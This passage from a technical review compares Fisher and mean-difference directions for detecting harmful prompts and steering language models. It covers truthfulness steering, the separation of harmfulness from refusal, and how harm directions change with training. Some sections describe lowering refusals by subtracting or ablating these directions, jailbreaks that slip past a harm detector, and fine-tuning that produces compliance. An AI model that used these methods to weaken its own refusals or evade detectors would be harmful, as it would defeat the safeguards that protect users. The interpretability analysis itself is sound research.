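$$\Sigma_T\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\,(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta) = \left[1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,J_{\max}\right]\delta .$$

The bracket is a number, so the pattern of the Fisher direction always points along the mean difference. For a ridge-regularised direction this is only approximately true. In the example, with $\lambda=\tau$ and classes of equal size, the pattern lies 23 degrees from $\delta$. In practice we don't need to recover the mean difference this way, because we already computed it to get the Fisher direction.

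### What the weights do not show

The weights of a Fisher direction don't describe how harmful prompts change the model's activations. In the example, the second weight is negative even though harmful prompts don't lower the second coordinate.

Cosines with the Fisher direction mislead in the same way. Suppose that anger in a prompt moves activations along $(0,1)$. The cosine of this direction with the Fisher direction is $-0.62$, which makes harm and anger look like near opposites, but its cosine with the mean difference is 0. A low or negative cosine between a harmfulness detector and another concept's direction is therefore weak evidence about how the model relates the two concepts. Comparing the two mean differences is more informative, although each still includes any cue that distinguishes the datasets. A mean difference shows only how activations differ between the classes, and later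 layers may not use that difference.

The example also shows how steering along the Fisher direction can go wrong. If the benign mean is at $(0,0)$ and the harmful mean at $(1,0)$, a step of $(1,0)$ takes the average benign activation to the average harmful one. A step of $(1,-0.8)$ along the Fisher direction lands 1.3 standard deviations from the harmful mean, because it moves the coordinates in opposite directions when they normally rise and fall together. Yet the Fisher probe's score rises by 1.64 for this step and by only 1 for the step that reaches the harmful mean. A rise in the probe's score is therefore no evidence that steering has worked, and checking that requires measuring what the model does.

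### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker made this measurement in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, without the chat template. They used TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers for truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They steered with the ridge directions from their detection tests and with the mean difference. For the main results, they read activations and steered at one layer slightly before the middle of each model.

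They measured steering towards truth by how much more likely the true answer became relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the odds of a positive word over a negative one.

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, but it also disrupts everything else that the model does. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker fixed the average side effect on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

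$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical. For each direction, Sadeghi and Becker tried six strengths and interpolated to find the steering effect at the same small $K$. This prevents a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbs the model more on neutral text, though the side effects on the test questions could still differ.

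The table gives the best values of $\lambda/\tau$ for each use, including any that were indistinguishable from the best in the data. The last three columns give steering effects as multiples of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For the last two columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best $\lambda$ on half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for detection | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for steering | Effect at $\lambda=\tau$ | Effect at the chosen $\lambda$ | Same, matched texts |
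|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best $\lambda$ for steering was larger than the best $\lambda$ for detection, so the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness in Llama, steering with a direction close to the best detector had only about a fifth of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

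A simple model accounts for much of this. If only the part of the push along the mean difference $\delta$ changes the behaviour, a direction's effect is proportional to its cosine with $\delta$ times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. At $\lambda=\tau$ the cosine was below 0.5, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as with $\delta$. For truthfulness in Llama, the model predicts an effect of 0.38 relative to that of $\delta$ at $\lambda=\tau$, but the measured value was 0.21. At $10\tau$ it predicts 0.74, which matches the measurement. It also predicts roughly where steering works best in all six cases. But it underestimates the effects in Gemma and those on sentiment, so the part of the push at right angles to $\delta$ probably changes the behaviour too.

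The difference between detection and steering is clearest in Gemma. Its mean difference barely detects truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63) but steers both, so a low AUROC does not rule out a direction for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which makes 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Directions nearer the mean difference worked better for steering in 59 of them, although in four of the 59 the best ranges for steering and detection overlapped. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 cases share three models and two datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments. When the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, the result held in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare.

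### Is an intermediate direction better?

The exact optimum is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% larger effect than the mean difference. But Sadeghi and Becker fitted these directions on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the unfinished sentence. When they fitted the directions on the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

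For truthfulness, the original texts gave no clear advantage. The 87% gain in Gemma with matched texts is mostly due to a weaker mean difference. Its effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Although intermediate directions beat the mean difference for truthfulness at some other layers, the mean difference is a sensible default for steering. Values of $\lambda$ between about $10\tau$ and $100\tau$ are worth trying if there is enough fresh data to confirm a gain.

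For a third concept, "unknown", steering with the mean difference had a clearly larger effect than steering with the best probe only in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models trivia questions, allowed them to reply "I don't know", and fitted directions that separate questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts from the rest. They then steered towards "unknown" and counted how many of the models' uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that they did not give consistently, became abstentions. The mean difference raised abstention on these questions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while the best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18.

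This concept may be the closest of the three to refusal, because the model declined to answer most of the "unknown" questions. Directions fitted on blunt harmful prompts also partly track whether the model declines. The gap between the best detector and the best steering direction could therefore be large for harmfulness, as with truthfulness in Llama, or almost absent, and we can't tell which from these results.

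### Carrying directions between models

A probe and a steering direction also need different conversions when we move them from one model to another, just as they do under whitening. Suppose the matrix $M_{A\to B}$ predicts model B's activations from model A's, and $M_{B\to A}$ does the reverse, each up to a constant. A step $\delta_A$ in model A becomes the step $M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$ in model B. For a probe, we need weights that give B's activations the score that A's would have received. Since

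$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B ,$$

up to a constant, those weights are $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted both matrices on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. When Gemma's mean difference was converted as a step, it steered Llama and Qwen 62 to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did. When the same vector was converted as a probe, it had almost no steering effect or a slightly negative one.

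With the correct conversions, probes transferred better than steering directions in 11 of 12 cases, which covered six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while a transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect.

This comparison somewhat favours probes, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Probes kept 65 to 79% of the distance between the classes, and by that measure they did better than steering in nine cases. The matrices also predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral ones, which could account for part of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. They call the result a tendency, which seems right. If the tendency extends to harmfulness, a developer could move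 a detector to a new model without collecting labelled activations again.

### Steering with a Fisher direction

Some researchers do steer with Fisher directions and report better results than with the mean difference. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DynaSteer, which steers a model towards correct reasoning while it works through a problem. DynaSteer acts on the outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, instead of on the whole residual stream.

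To get labels, Wang and colleagues take sentences at which the model is uncertain how to continue and let it finish the solution several times from each. A sentence counts as correct if every continuation reaches the right answer and as wrong if none does, and they discard the rest. They group the differences between correct and wrong activations into clusters, which they interpret as kinds of reasoning, and fit a Fisher direction $w$ in each. When the model later writes an uncertain sentence, DynaSteer discards it and has the model write it again while pushing the activations along these directions with strength

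$$\eta(h) = \alpha\,\tanh\!\left(\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - w\cdot h}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct sentences, and $\alpha$ sets the maximum strength. An activation that scores at or above the average correct sentence gets no push. One that scores a standard deviation below gets $\tanh(1) = 76\%$ of the maximum.

The evidence for the Fisher direction comes from replacing it with the mean difference in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measuring the share of problems solved.

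| Test set | No steering | Mean difference | Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.6% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 50.3% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

The Fisher direction does better than the mean difference on all five sets, by 1.4 to 5 percentage points. The largest gain, on AMC23, is only two problems out of 40. The ablation table includes no confidence intervals.

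These results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's, because DynaSteer uses the direction $w$ for both detection and steering. The score $w\cdot h$ sets the strength of the push, and the push is along $w$. Switching to the Fisher direction changes both, so the whole gain could come from better detection. Wang and colleagues report that with the mean difference, DynaSteer pushed correct reasoning 39% as strongly as wrong reasoning, and that the Fisher direction reduced this unwanted steering. They also did not hold the side effect fixed. Computing the score with the Fisher direction while pushing along the mean difference would show whether the gain comes from better detection or from a better steering direction.

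Sadeghi and Becker tried such a combination for "unknown", steering along the mean difference only when a regularised Fisher probe flagged the question. This turned uncertain errors into abstentions more often than steering every question at a strength that lost as many correct answers: 29 against 25 percentage points in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. However, using the model's uncertainty about its first word to decide when to steer worked about as well, so the hidden state may not have been essential.

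### Separation and reliable steering

Good separation between the classes predicts successful steering, even though the best detector is not the best steering direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found this with 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mean-difference steering worked more reliably when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

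Both findings can be true because Braun compares different behaviours using one kind of direction, while Sadeghi and Becker compare different directions for one concept. Good separation along the mean difference may indicate that a behaviour is close to linear and therefore easy to steer, but tilting the direction to increase the separation won't necessarily improve steering.

Pham and colleagues come close to making that inference. Because they treat the mean difference and the Fisher direction as well aligned, they use $\delta^\top(S_W+\gamma I)^{-1}\delta$, with $\gamma$ a small constant, to measure how good a steering direction is. This quantity is the maximum of the regularised Fisher criterion, so it measures how well the best linear detector separates the classes. In the suppressor example, without regularisation and with $\Sigma$ in place of $S_W$, the maximum is 2.78, while the mean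 difference scores only 1 on the same criterion. Gemma's mean difference works for steering but barely for detection, which suggests that neither number reliably indicates how well a direction steers.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also use a covariance matrix to relate probes to steering directions, but for a different purpose. They work at the model's output, where each token has a vector whose dot product with the final activation determines how likely the token is. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" therefore acts as a probe for gender.

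Park and colleagues wanted a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and the language of a text, are perpendicular. Ordinary dot products don't guarantee this. They propose the causal inner product

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top C^{-1} v ,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. Under their assumptions, multiplying a concept's probe by $C^{-1}$ gives the step that changes this concept and leaves independent ones alone.

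The formula resembles Fisher's, but $C$ is computed without prompts or labels and does not measure noise within a class. The formula converts a probe $w$ into the steering direction $C^{-1}w$, while the filter–pattern identity gives $\Sigma_T w$, where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of the activations. The definitions of $C$ and $\Sigma_T$ do not guarantee that these directions are the same. A paper that reports a "covariance-corrected" direction therefore needs to state which covariance it used and whether the direction is meant for detection or steering.

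### A causal test with harmful prompts

For harm itself, Mohammad and Bayazıt report that removing HERALD's Fisher direction from the activations changed refusal rates most at middle depth. They compared the result with other layers and with no intervention, but not with removing other directions at the same layer. We would need to compare it with removing a random direction to tell how much of the change any removal at that depth would cause, and with removing the mean difference to tell whether the covariance correction matters. A refusal direction would have been the most useful control, because there is causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and the Fisher direction may have affected refusals only because it overlaps with the refusal direction.

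## What the directions show about how models represent harm

Most of the evidence about how models represent harm comes from plain mean differences. Only HERALD's layer-by-layer scores use Fisher directions. The mean difference has an advantage for studying representation because it describes how activations differ between the classes, while the Fisher direction is a filter whose weights partly cancel noise.

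### Harmfulness and refusal

The main evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used mean differences. Activations cluster mostly by harmfulness at the last instruction token and mostly by refusal at the last template token. To place a prompt in a cluster, the researchers compare its activation with the two class means:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\, m_{\text{harm}}) - \cos(h,\, m_{\text{benign}}).$$

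This is a mean-difference probe, except that it first scales the activation and both means to unit length. It classifies a prompt as harmful when the score is positive.

The clusters describe averages, and individual prompts fit them less well. The table shows how often the score at the last instruction token, averaged over layers, still had the correct sign for prompts that the models handled wrongly.

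| Model | Harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama-2, activations for the harmful requests that the model answers almost always fall on the harmful side. In the other two models, more than 40% fall on the harmless side, so these models may answer some harmful requests because they don't represent them as harmful. Zero may also be the wrong threshold for these models, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

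To test cause and effect, they steered with each direction. The harmfulness direction is the mean difference at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the mean difference at the last template token. When added to the activations of harmless instructions at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

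Steering along either direction makes the model refuse, so refusal rates can't show whether the two directions do different things inside the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering should produce "Certainly" if it makes the model represent the prompt as harmful, and "No" if it only makes the model refuse.

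| Direction added to a harmless instruction | Effect on an ordinary request | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | More refusals | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | Mostly stays "No" |

The reverse test gave a consistent result. When the researchers subtracted the harmfulness direction from the model's activations on harmful instructions, the model began to answer "No", as if the instructions were harmless. Subtracting the refusal direction did not have this effect.

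This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. Their low cosine similarity, about 0.1, adds little to that evidence, because the directions come from different token positions and position alone can change a direction a lot.

It is less clear that the first direction represents harm in the sense of the damage a helpful answer would do. It might instead represent dangerous topics, since the harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic, and a model that took an instruction to be about something dangerous might well answer "Certainly" too. The refused harmless requests from XSTest are some evidence against this, because most fall on the harmless side even though they contain alarming words.

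Removing refusal from a model also has little effect on detection. Llorente-Saguer reports that AUROC changes by at most 0.003, but the study's per-model results show changes of up to 0.007 for the soft-AUC direction and 0.014 for the mean difference.

Some jailbreaks also lower the refusal score while the harmfulness score stays high. Zhao and colleagues found this for some prompts with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens optimised to get an answer. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies prompts by that score. Among successful jailbreaks, it caught 91 to 100% of those with suffixes but only 42 to 75% of the persuasive ones.

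### Nearly perpendicular directions that both detect harm

Even if harmfulness is separate from refusal, it may not correspond to a single direction. Llorente-Saguer compared two directions in four small chat models, using the same templated prompts for both. One is the soft-AUC direction for the maximum over tokens, and the other is the mean difference at the last token. At the same layer, they are 73 degrees apart on average. Each still works on the other's activations:

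| Direction | AUROC on its own activations | AUROC on the other's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over tokens, soft-AUC | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Last token, mean difference | 0.991 | 0.940 |

Two such different directions can both separate the classes because a good detector doesn't need to point exactly along the mean difference. Suppose the within-class standard deviation is 1 in every direction. If a direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the mean difference $\delta$, the gap between the projected means is $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$, and for Gaussian classes

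$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A direction 73 degrees from $\delta$, the difference between the class means, keeps only 29% of the gap between them. If the means are 10 standard deviations apart, that still leaves 2.9 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.98. Two perpendicular directions can also both separate the classes well. If $\delta$ lies halfway between them, each keeps 71% of the gap, so with means 4 standard deviations apart each has an AUROC of 0.98.

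Directions 73 degrees apart are still closer than chance would predict. These models have between 896 and 2,048 dimensions, where two random directions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular. The cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, roughly ten times the typical size for two random directions.

To find out whether one direction depends on the other, Llorente-Saguer projected the last-token direction out of the activations. For a unit direction $u$, this means replacing each activation by

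$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u,$$

which sets its score along $u$ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. After a refit on what remained, the AUROC for the maximum over templated prompts changed by 0.006 on average, and slightly upwards. For the maximum over raw prompts it fell by 0.002. A detector that uses the maximum therefore doesn't need the last-token direction. The study did not try the reverse, removing a max-pooled direction from last-token activations.

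Projecting out the last-token direction left between 89% and 99% of the length of the max-pooled mean differences. The lengths of perpendicular parts combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so where 89% remained, the part removed had $\sqrt{1-0.89^2} = 46\%$ of the original length. Llorente-Saguer instead infers from the 89% that the last-token direction accounts for at most 11% of the vector. The max-pooled mean difference therefore overlaps substantially with the last-token direction in at least one model, although removing the overlap didn't hurt detection.

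### Removing a direction and fitting another

Llorente-Saguer also removed each protocol's own mean difference and fitted a new soft-AUC direction. The average AUROC fell to 0.60 for the maximum over raw prompts and to 0.78 for the last token of templated prompts. The 0.78 figure is uncertain because two tables for the same procedure list different values for Llama-3.2, 0.81 and 0.60. Llorente-Saguer interprets the drop in AUROC as evidence that harm is concentrated along one direction within each protocol.

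The AUROC would fall like this however widely harm was spread across directions. Removing the mean difference makes the two class means identical on the fitting prompts, so every linear score has the same average for both classes and, if the scores are Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose harm raises two independent coordinates by 2 each, and each has a variance of 1. Either coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. The mean difference is $(2,2)$, and projecting it out removes both signals, because the classes have the same mean along the only remaining direction, $(1,-1)$. Any AUROC above 0.5 on new prompts must come from other differences, such as the shape of the distributions or a different mean difference in the held-out sources.

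Removing a Fisher direction can leave the classes partly separable. In the worked example with $\delta = (3,1)$ and variances of 9 and 0.25, the Fisher direction has an AUROC of 0.94. After we project it out, the remaining direction still has an AUROC of 0.75, because the Fisher direction is 67 degrees from the mean difference and removing it leaves most of that difference intact. Projecting out the mean difference instead lowers the AUROC to 0.50.

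This could explain why a similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) removed the direction of a trained linear probe and found that a second probe, trained afterward, was also highly accurate. They take this as a sign that harm has a more complex structure than one direction. However, a trained probe usually doesn't point along the mean difference, so removing its direction leaves some difference between the class means that the next probe can use. Neither experiment measures how many separate features of harm a model has.

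### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A more direct approach is to fit a direction for each kind of harm and compare the directions. Shah and colleagues did this for 55 subconcepts, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hate, in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes by gradient descent, so their directions are neither Fisher directions nor mean differences. In most experiments they read the attention outputs, which the attention step adds to the residual stream, instead of the stream itself. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and ten benign ones from Alpaca.

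They stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along successive perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number $m$ of directions that accounts for a chosen share $\tau_E$ of the total squared length:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \ge \tau_E .$$

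At a 95% threshold, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last, so the 55 directions are nearly parallel in those layers. If they all had the same length and the same cosine with one another, that cosine would have to be at least about 0.95.

Zhao and colleagues found much more variety in the same collection of harmful questions, using mean differences at the last instruction token of Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for the hate, harassment and violence category had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. If all pairs had that cosine, the dominant direction would account for about 60% of the squared length, well short of 95%. The same category's refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.89 with the other refusal directions, as one would expect if the model refuses in much the same way whatever the topic.

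The choice of benign prompts may largely explain why the directions in Shah and colleagues' results are nearly parallel. All 55 probes compare questions about harm with ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they share any difference between the two datasets. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a perpendicular part specific to one kind of harm. The common part makes up 95% of the direction's squared length when it is 4.4 times as long as the specific part. This common part could be a general concept of harm or the difference between a question and an instruction. Subtracting the average of the 55 vectors before computing the rank would show how much structure the specific parts have.

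The probes also transferred poorly to new data. Shah and colleagues combined them by taking the highest of the 55 outputs, then tested the combined probe on HarmBench and school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy was 65% with attention outputs and 60% with the residual stream, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the directions miss so much new harm, they are weak evidence about the geometry of harm in general.

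Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the differences between categories matter to the model. They took harmful instructions about hate, harassment and violence, added the question about harm, and subtracted various harmfulness directions. At the best layer for each direction, the model answered "No" in:

| Category of the harmfulness direction | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
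| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

A single harmfulness vector steers some categories far better than others, and averaging the categories loses almost half of the effect on this category. But some directions transfer completely, as the result for adult content shows.

Maruyama and Pace found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B, using mean differences for seven categories of harm. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were fairly close together. Privacy was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination fell in between. Some of this arrangement also appeared when the model had random weights, so it must partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

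The most plausible account is that the harm categories share a component and each have their own components too. The size of the shared component depends on the probe, the token position and the benign prompts, and none of these studies separates it from differences between datasets.

Shah and colleagues also steered by subtracting the dominant direction, which raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the reply test, in which Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model judge harmful requests to be harmless. That should, if anything, make the model answer more of them. The two teams steered different parts of different models, which may explain the conflict. A simpler possibility is that singular value decomposition gives its vectors an arbitrary sign, so subtracting the dominant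 one removes harmfulness only if it happens to point towards harm.

### The depth at which harm appears

Mohammad and Bayazıt use HERALD's Fisher directions to plot how a prompt's score changes with depth. The score at each layer is the cosine between the prompt's last-token activation and that layer's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for harmful prompts stay near zero until about layer 8, then rise through the middle layers and end at about 0.4 or more. Average scores for benign prompts stay within one standard deviation of zero.

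They also report two of HERALD's features for each category of harm: the average onset layer and the share of layer-to-layer steps in which the score rises.

| Category | Onset, Llama-3.1-8B | Rising steps, Llama-3.1-8B | Onset, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4 | 83% | 5.9 |
| Violence | 9.1 | 81% | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 11.3 | 77% | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 72% | 11.9 |
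| Direct harmful requests | 14.2 | 79% | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 58% | 21.3 |
| Benign prompts | not reported | 49% | not reported |

The order is the same in both models, which suggests that the categories differ systematically. The pattern is faint for social stereotypes. In Llama, the score rises at about 18 of the 31 steps between layers for stereotypes and 15 for benign prompts.

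Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret the rise as the model gradually resolving harmful intent with depth. However, each layer has its own direction, so scores from different layers don't measure the same thing. For example, if an activation stays at $(0.6, 0.8)$ across two layers whose directions are $(1,0)$ and then $(0,1)$, its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A rising score could also mean that activations point more consistently in one direction at later layers, or that the variation unrelated to harm shrinks relative to the length of the activation.

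The paper supports the interpretation with a proposition that assumes what it is meant to show. The proposition concludes that harmful prompts' scores rise while benign prompts' scores stay near zero, but one of its premises is that harmful prompts' projections increase with depth while benign ones stay bounded. After a reviewer objected that this nearly restates the observation, Mohammad and Bayazıt added a formal version that instead assumes Fisher's criterion never decreases from one layer to the next.

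The new conclusion doesn't follow either. Fisher's criterion can rise while the gap between the projected means shrinks, if the within-class variance shrinks enough. If the gap falls from 2 to 1 and the variance from 1 to 0.1, the criterion rises from 4 to 10. The dot product of the Fisher direction and the difference between the class means, $\delta$, is proportional to $\delta^\top S_W^{-1}\delta$, which is positive whenever the means differ. The two are therefore not perpendicular, so the proof sketch can't use perpendicularity to explain why benign scores stay near zero. A direction perpendicular to $\delta$ would also give both classes the same average score.

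In the table, jailbreaks have the earliest onset layer, about seven layers before direct requests. This also fits poorly with the explanation that a jailbreak's intent is hidden at first and emerges gradually, since jailbreaks should then have a late onset and direct requests an early one. Early layers may instead respond to surface features of jailbreaks, such as length or role-play framing.

Detection performance is a fairer way to compare depths, because scores from different layers don't need to share a scale. HERALD's average F1 on Llama was 80.4 with only the first ten layers, 84.2 with the middle third and 84.9 with the last third. So information about harm increases with depth, with most of the gain by the middle layers. The depth at which harm becomes detectable also depends on the prompts and the model. On blunt prompts, detection worked well from the early layers onwards in most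 of the small models Llorente-Saguer tested.

To follow one feature through the model, we could hold a single direction $w$ fixed across all layers. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the change in score from one layer to the next is then

$$w\cdot h_{\ell+1} - w\cdot h_\ell = w\cdot(\text{Attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell),$$

up to the rescaling that real transformers apply. This would show which layers write along $w$ for harmful prompts, although it would miss information that the model stores along other directions at earlier layers.

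### What training changes

Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that models already have a harmfulness direction before chat training teaches them to refuse. In base models, mean-difference directions detect harm with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The table shows how far the direction rotates between the base and chat versions of each family. It also shows how well the base direction detects harm in the chat model, with the change from the chat model's own direction in brackets.

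| Family | Angle | AUROC of base direction | TPR at 1% FPR of base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 (+0.001) | 0.815 (−0.006) |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 (−0.002) | 0.597 (−0.046) |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 (−0.010) | 0.754 (−0.073) |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 (−0.057) | 0.175 (−0.576) |

In three model families, a detector fitted on the base model would still work well after chat training. In Gemma-3, it would catch less than 20% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a direction fitted on the chat model catches 75%.

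Chat training can rotate the mean difference without erasing the old one. If training keeps $\delta$ unchanged and adds a new class difference at right angles to it, the angle depends on the relative length of the new part. A new part 0.3 times as long as $\delta$ rotates the mean difference by 17 degrees, and one 3.3 times as long rotates it by 73 degrees. Gemma-3's base direction still has an AUROC of 0.92 in the chat model, so at least part of the old difference survives. The results don't show what the new part is. It could be linked to refusal, or to a general change in how the model represents instructions.

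Maruyama and Pace's directions from different stages of Olmo's training fall into three groups by similarity: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and chat training. The direction changes most when the base model first trains on example conversations, and it changes little in the later stages of chat training.

The directions for all seven categories of harm shift at almost the same times, and the average activation of harmless prompts shifts with them. Much of the change therefore seems to be a reorganisation of the whole representation space. Fitting a direction between two benign datasets at the same stages would help to test this. If that direction shifted as much as the harm directions when chat training began, the shift would have little to do with harm.

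Steering shows more clearly when the directions become useful. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six stages of training and added them to the activations of the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of the test prompts without steering. Directions from the start of training made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards changed the refusal rate predictably, and those from the finished model had much larger effects.

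Early models may have had a usable representation of harm despite this pattern. An early direction is fitted to the early model's activations, and later training may have moved the same information elsewhere. Steering each model with its own direction would avoid this problem, but early models don't refuse, so the test would need to measure a behaviour other than refusal.

Adding a direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal, which fits the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found.

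Later training can also change refusal without much effect on the harmfulness score. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the average harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. The training was narrow and used few examples, so this is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

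### Decoding harm and using it

If a direction detects harm, a linear score can extract the label from the activations, but later layers may not use that information. In the Olmo study, for example, the directions separated unmatched prompts near the start of training, when the model could not yet have been using a concept of harm. Matching the prompts would remove the cue that made this possible, but even a perfect detector of harm could rely on information that the model doesn't use.

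Interventions come closer to showing that a model uses a direction, although each kind has its own limitation. Adding a direction shows that later layers respond to it, but can create activations that no real prompt would produce, so the response may not reflect how the model normally processes prompts. Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction at the last instruction token but added it to every token of the instruction, including positions where harmful and harmless prompts may not differ along that direction.

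Removing a direction tests whether the model's behavior depends on it. When Mohammad and Bayazıt removed HERALD's Fisher direction at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on 200 jailbreak prompts fell from 94.5% to 61%. Removing the layer 4 direction lowered it only to 89%, and removing the layer 30 direction lowered it only to 88%. The small effect at layer 30 is weak evidence that the middle layers matter more for refusal, because a change at layer 30 can affect only the two layers after it. Since the model still refused most prompts after the middle-layer removal, its refusals can't depend entirely on that direction at that layer.

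The covariance correction makes such a test harder to interpret. In the worked example, projecting out the Fisher direction leaves 92% of the length of the mean difference, so if the model still refuses, it may be using the part that remains. If it stops refusing, the cause may be the loss of a component that is in the Fisher direction only because it helps cancel noise.

A more controlled test would exchange scores between matched prompts. For a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same wording and format, we could change the harmless activation to

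$$h_{\text{benign}} + \left(w\cdot h_{\text{harm}} - w\cdot h_{\text{benign}}\right)w,$$

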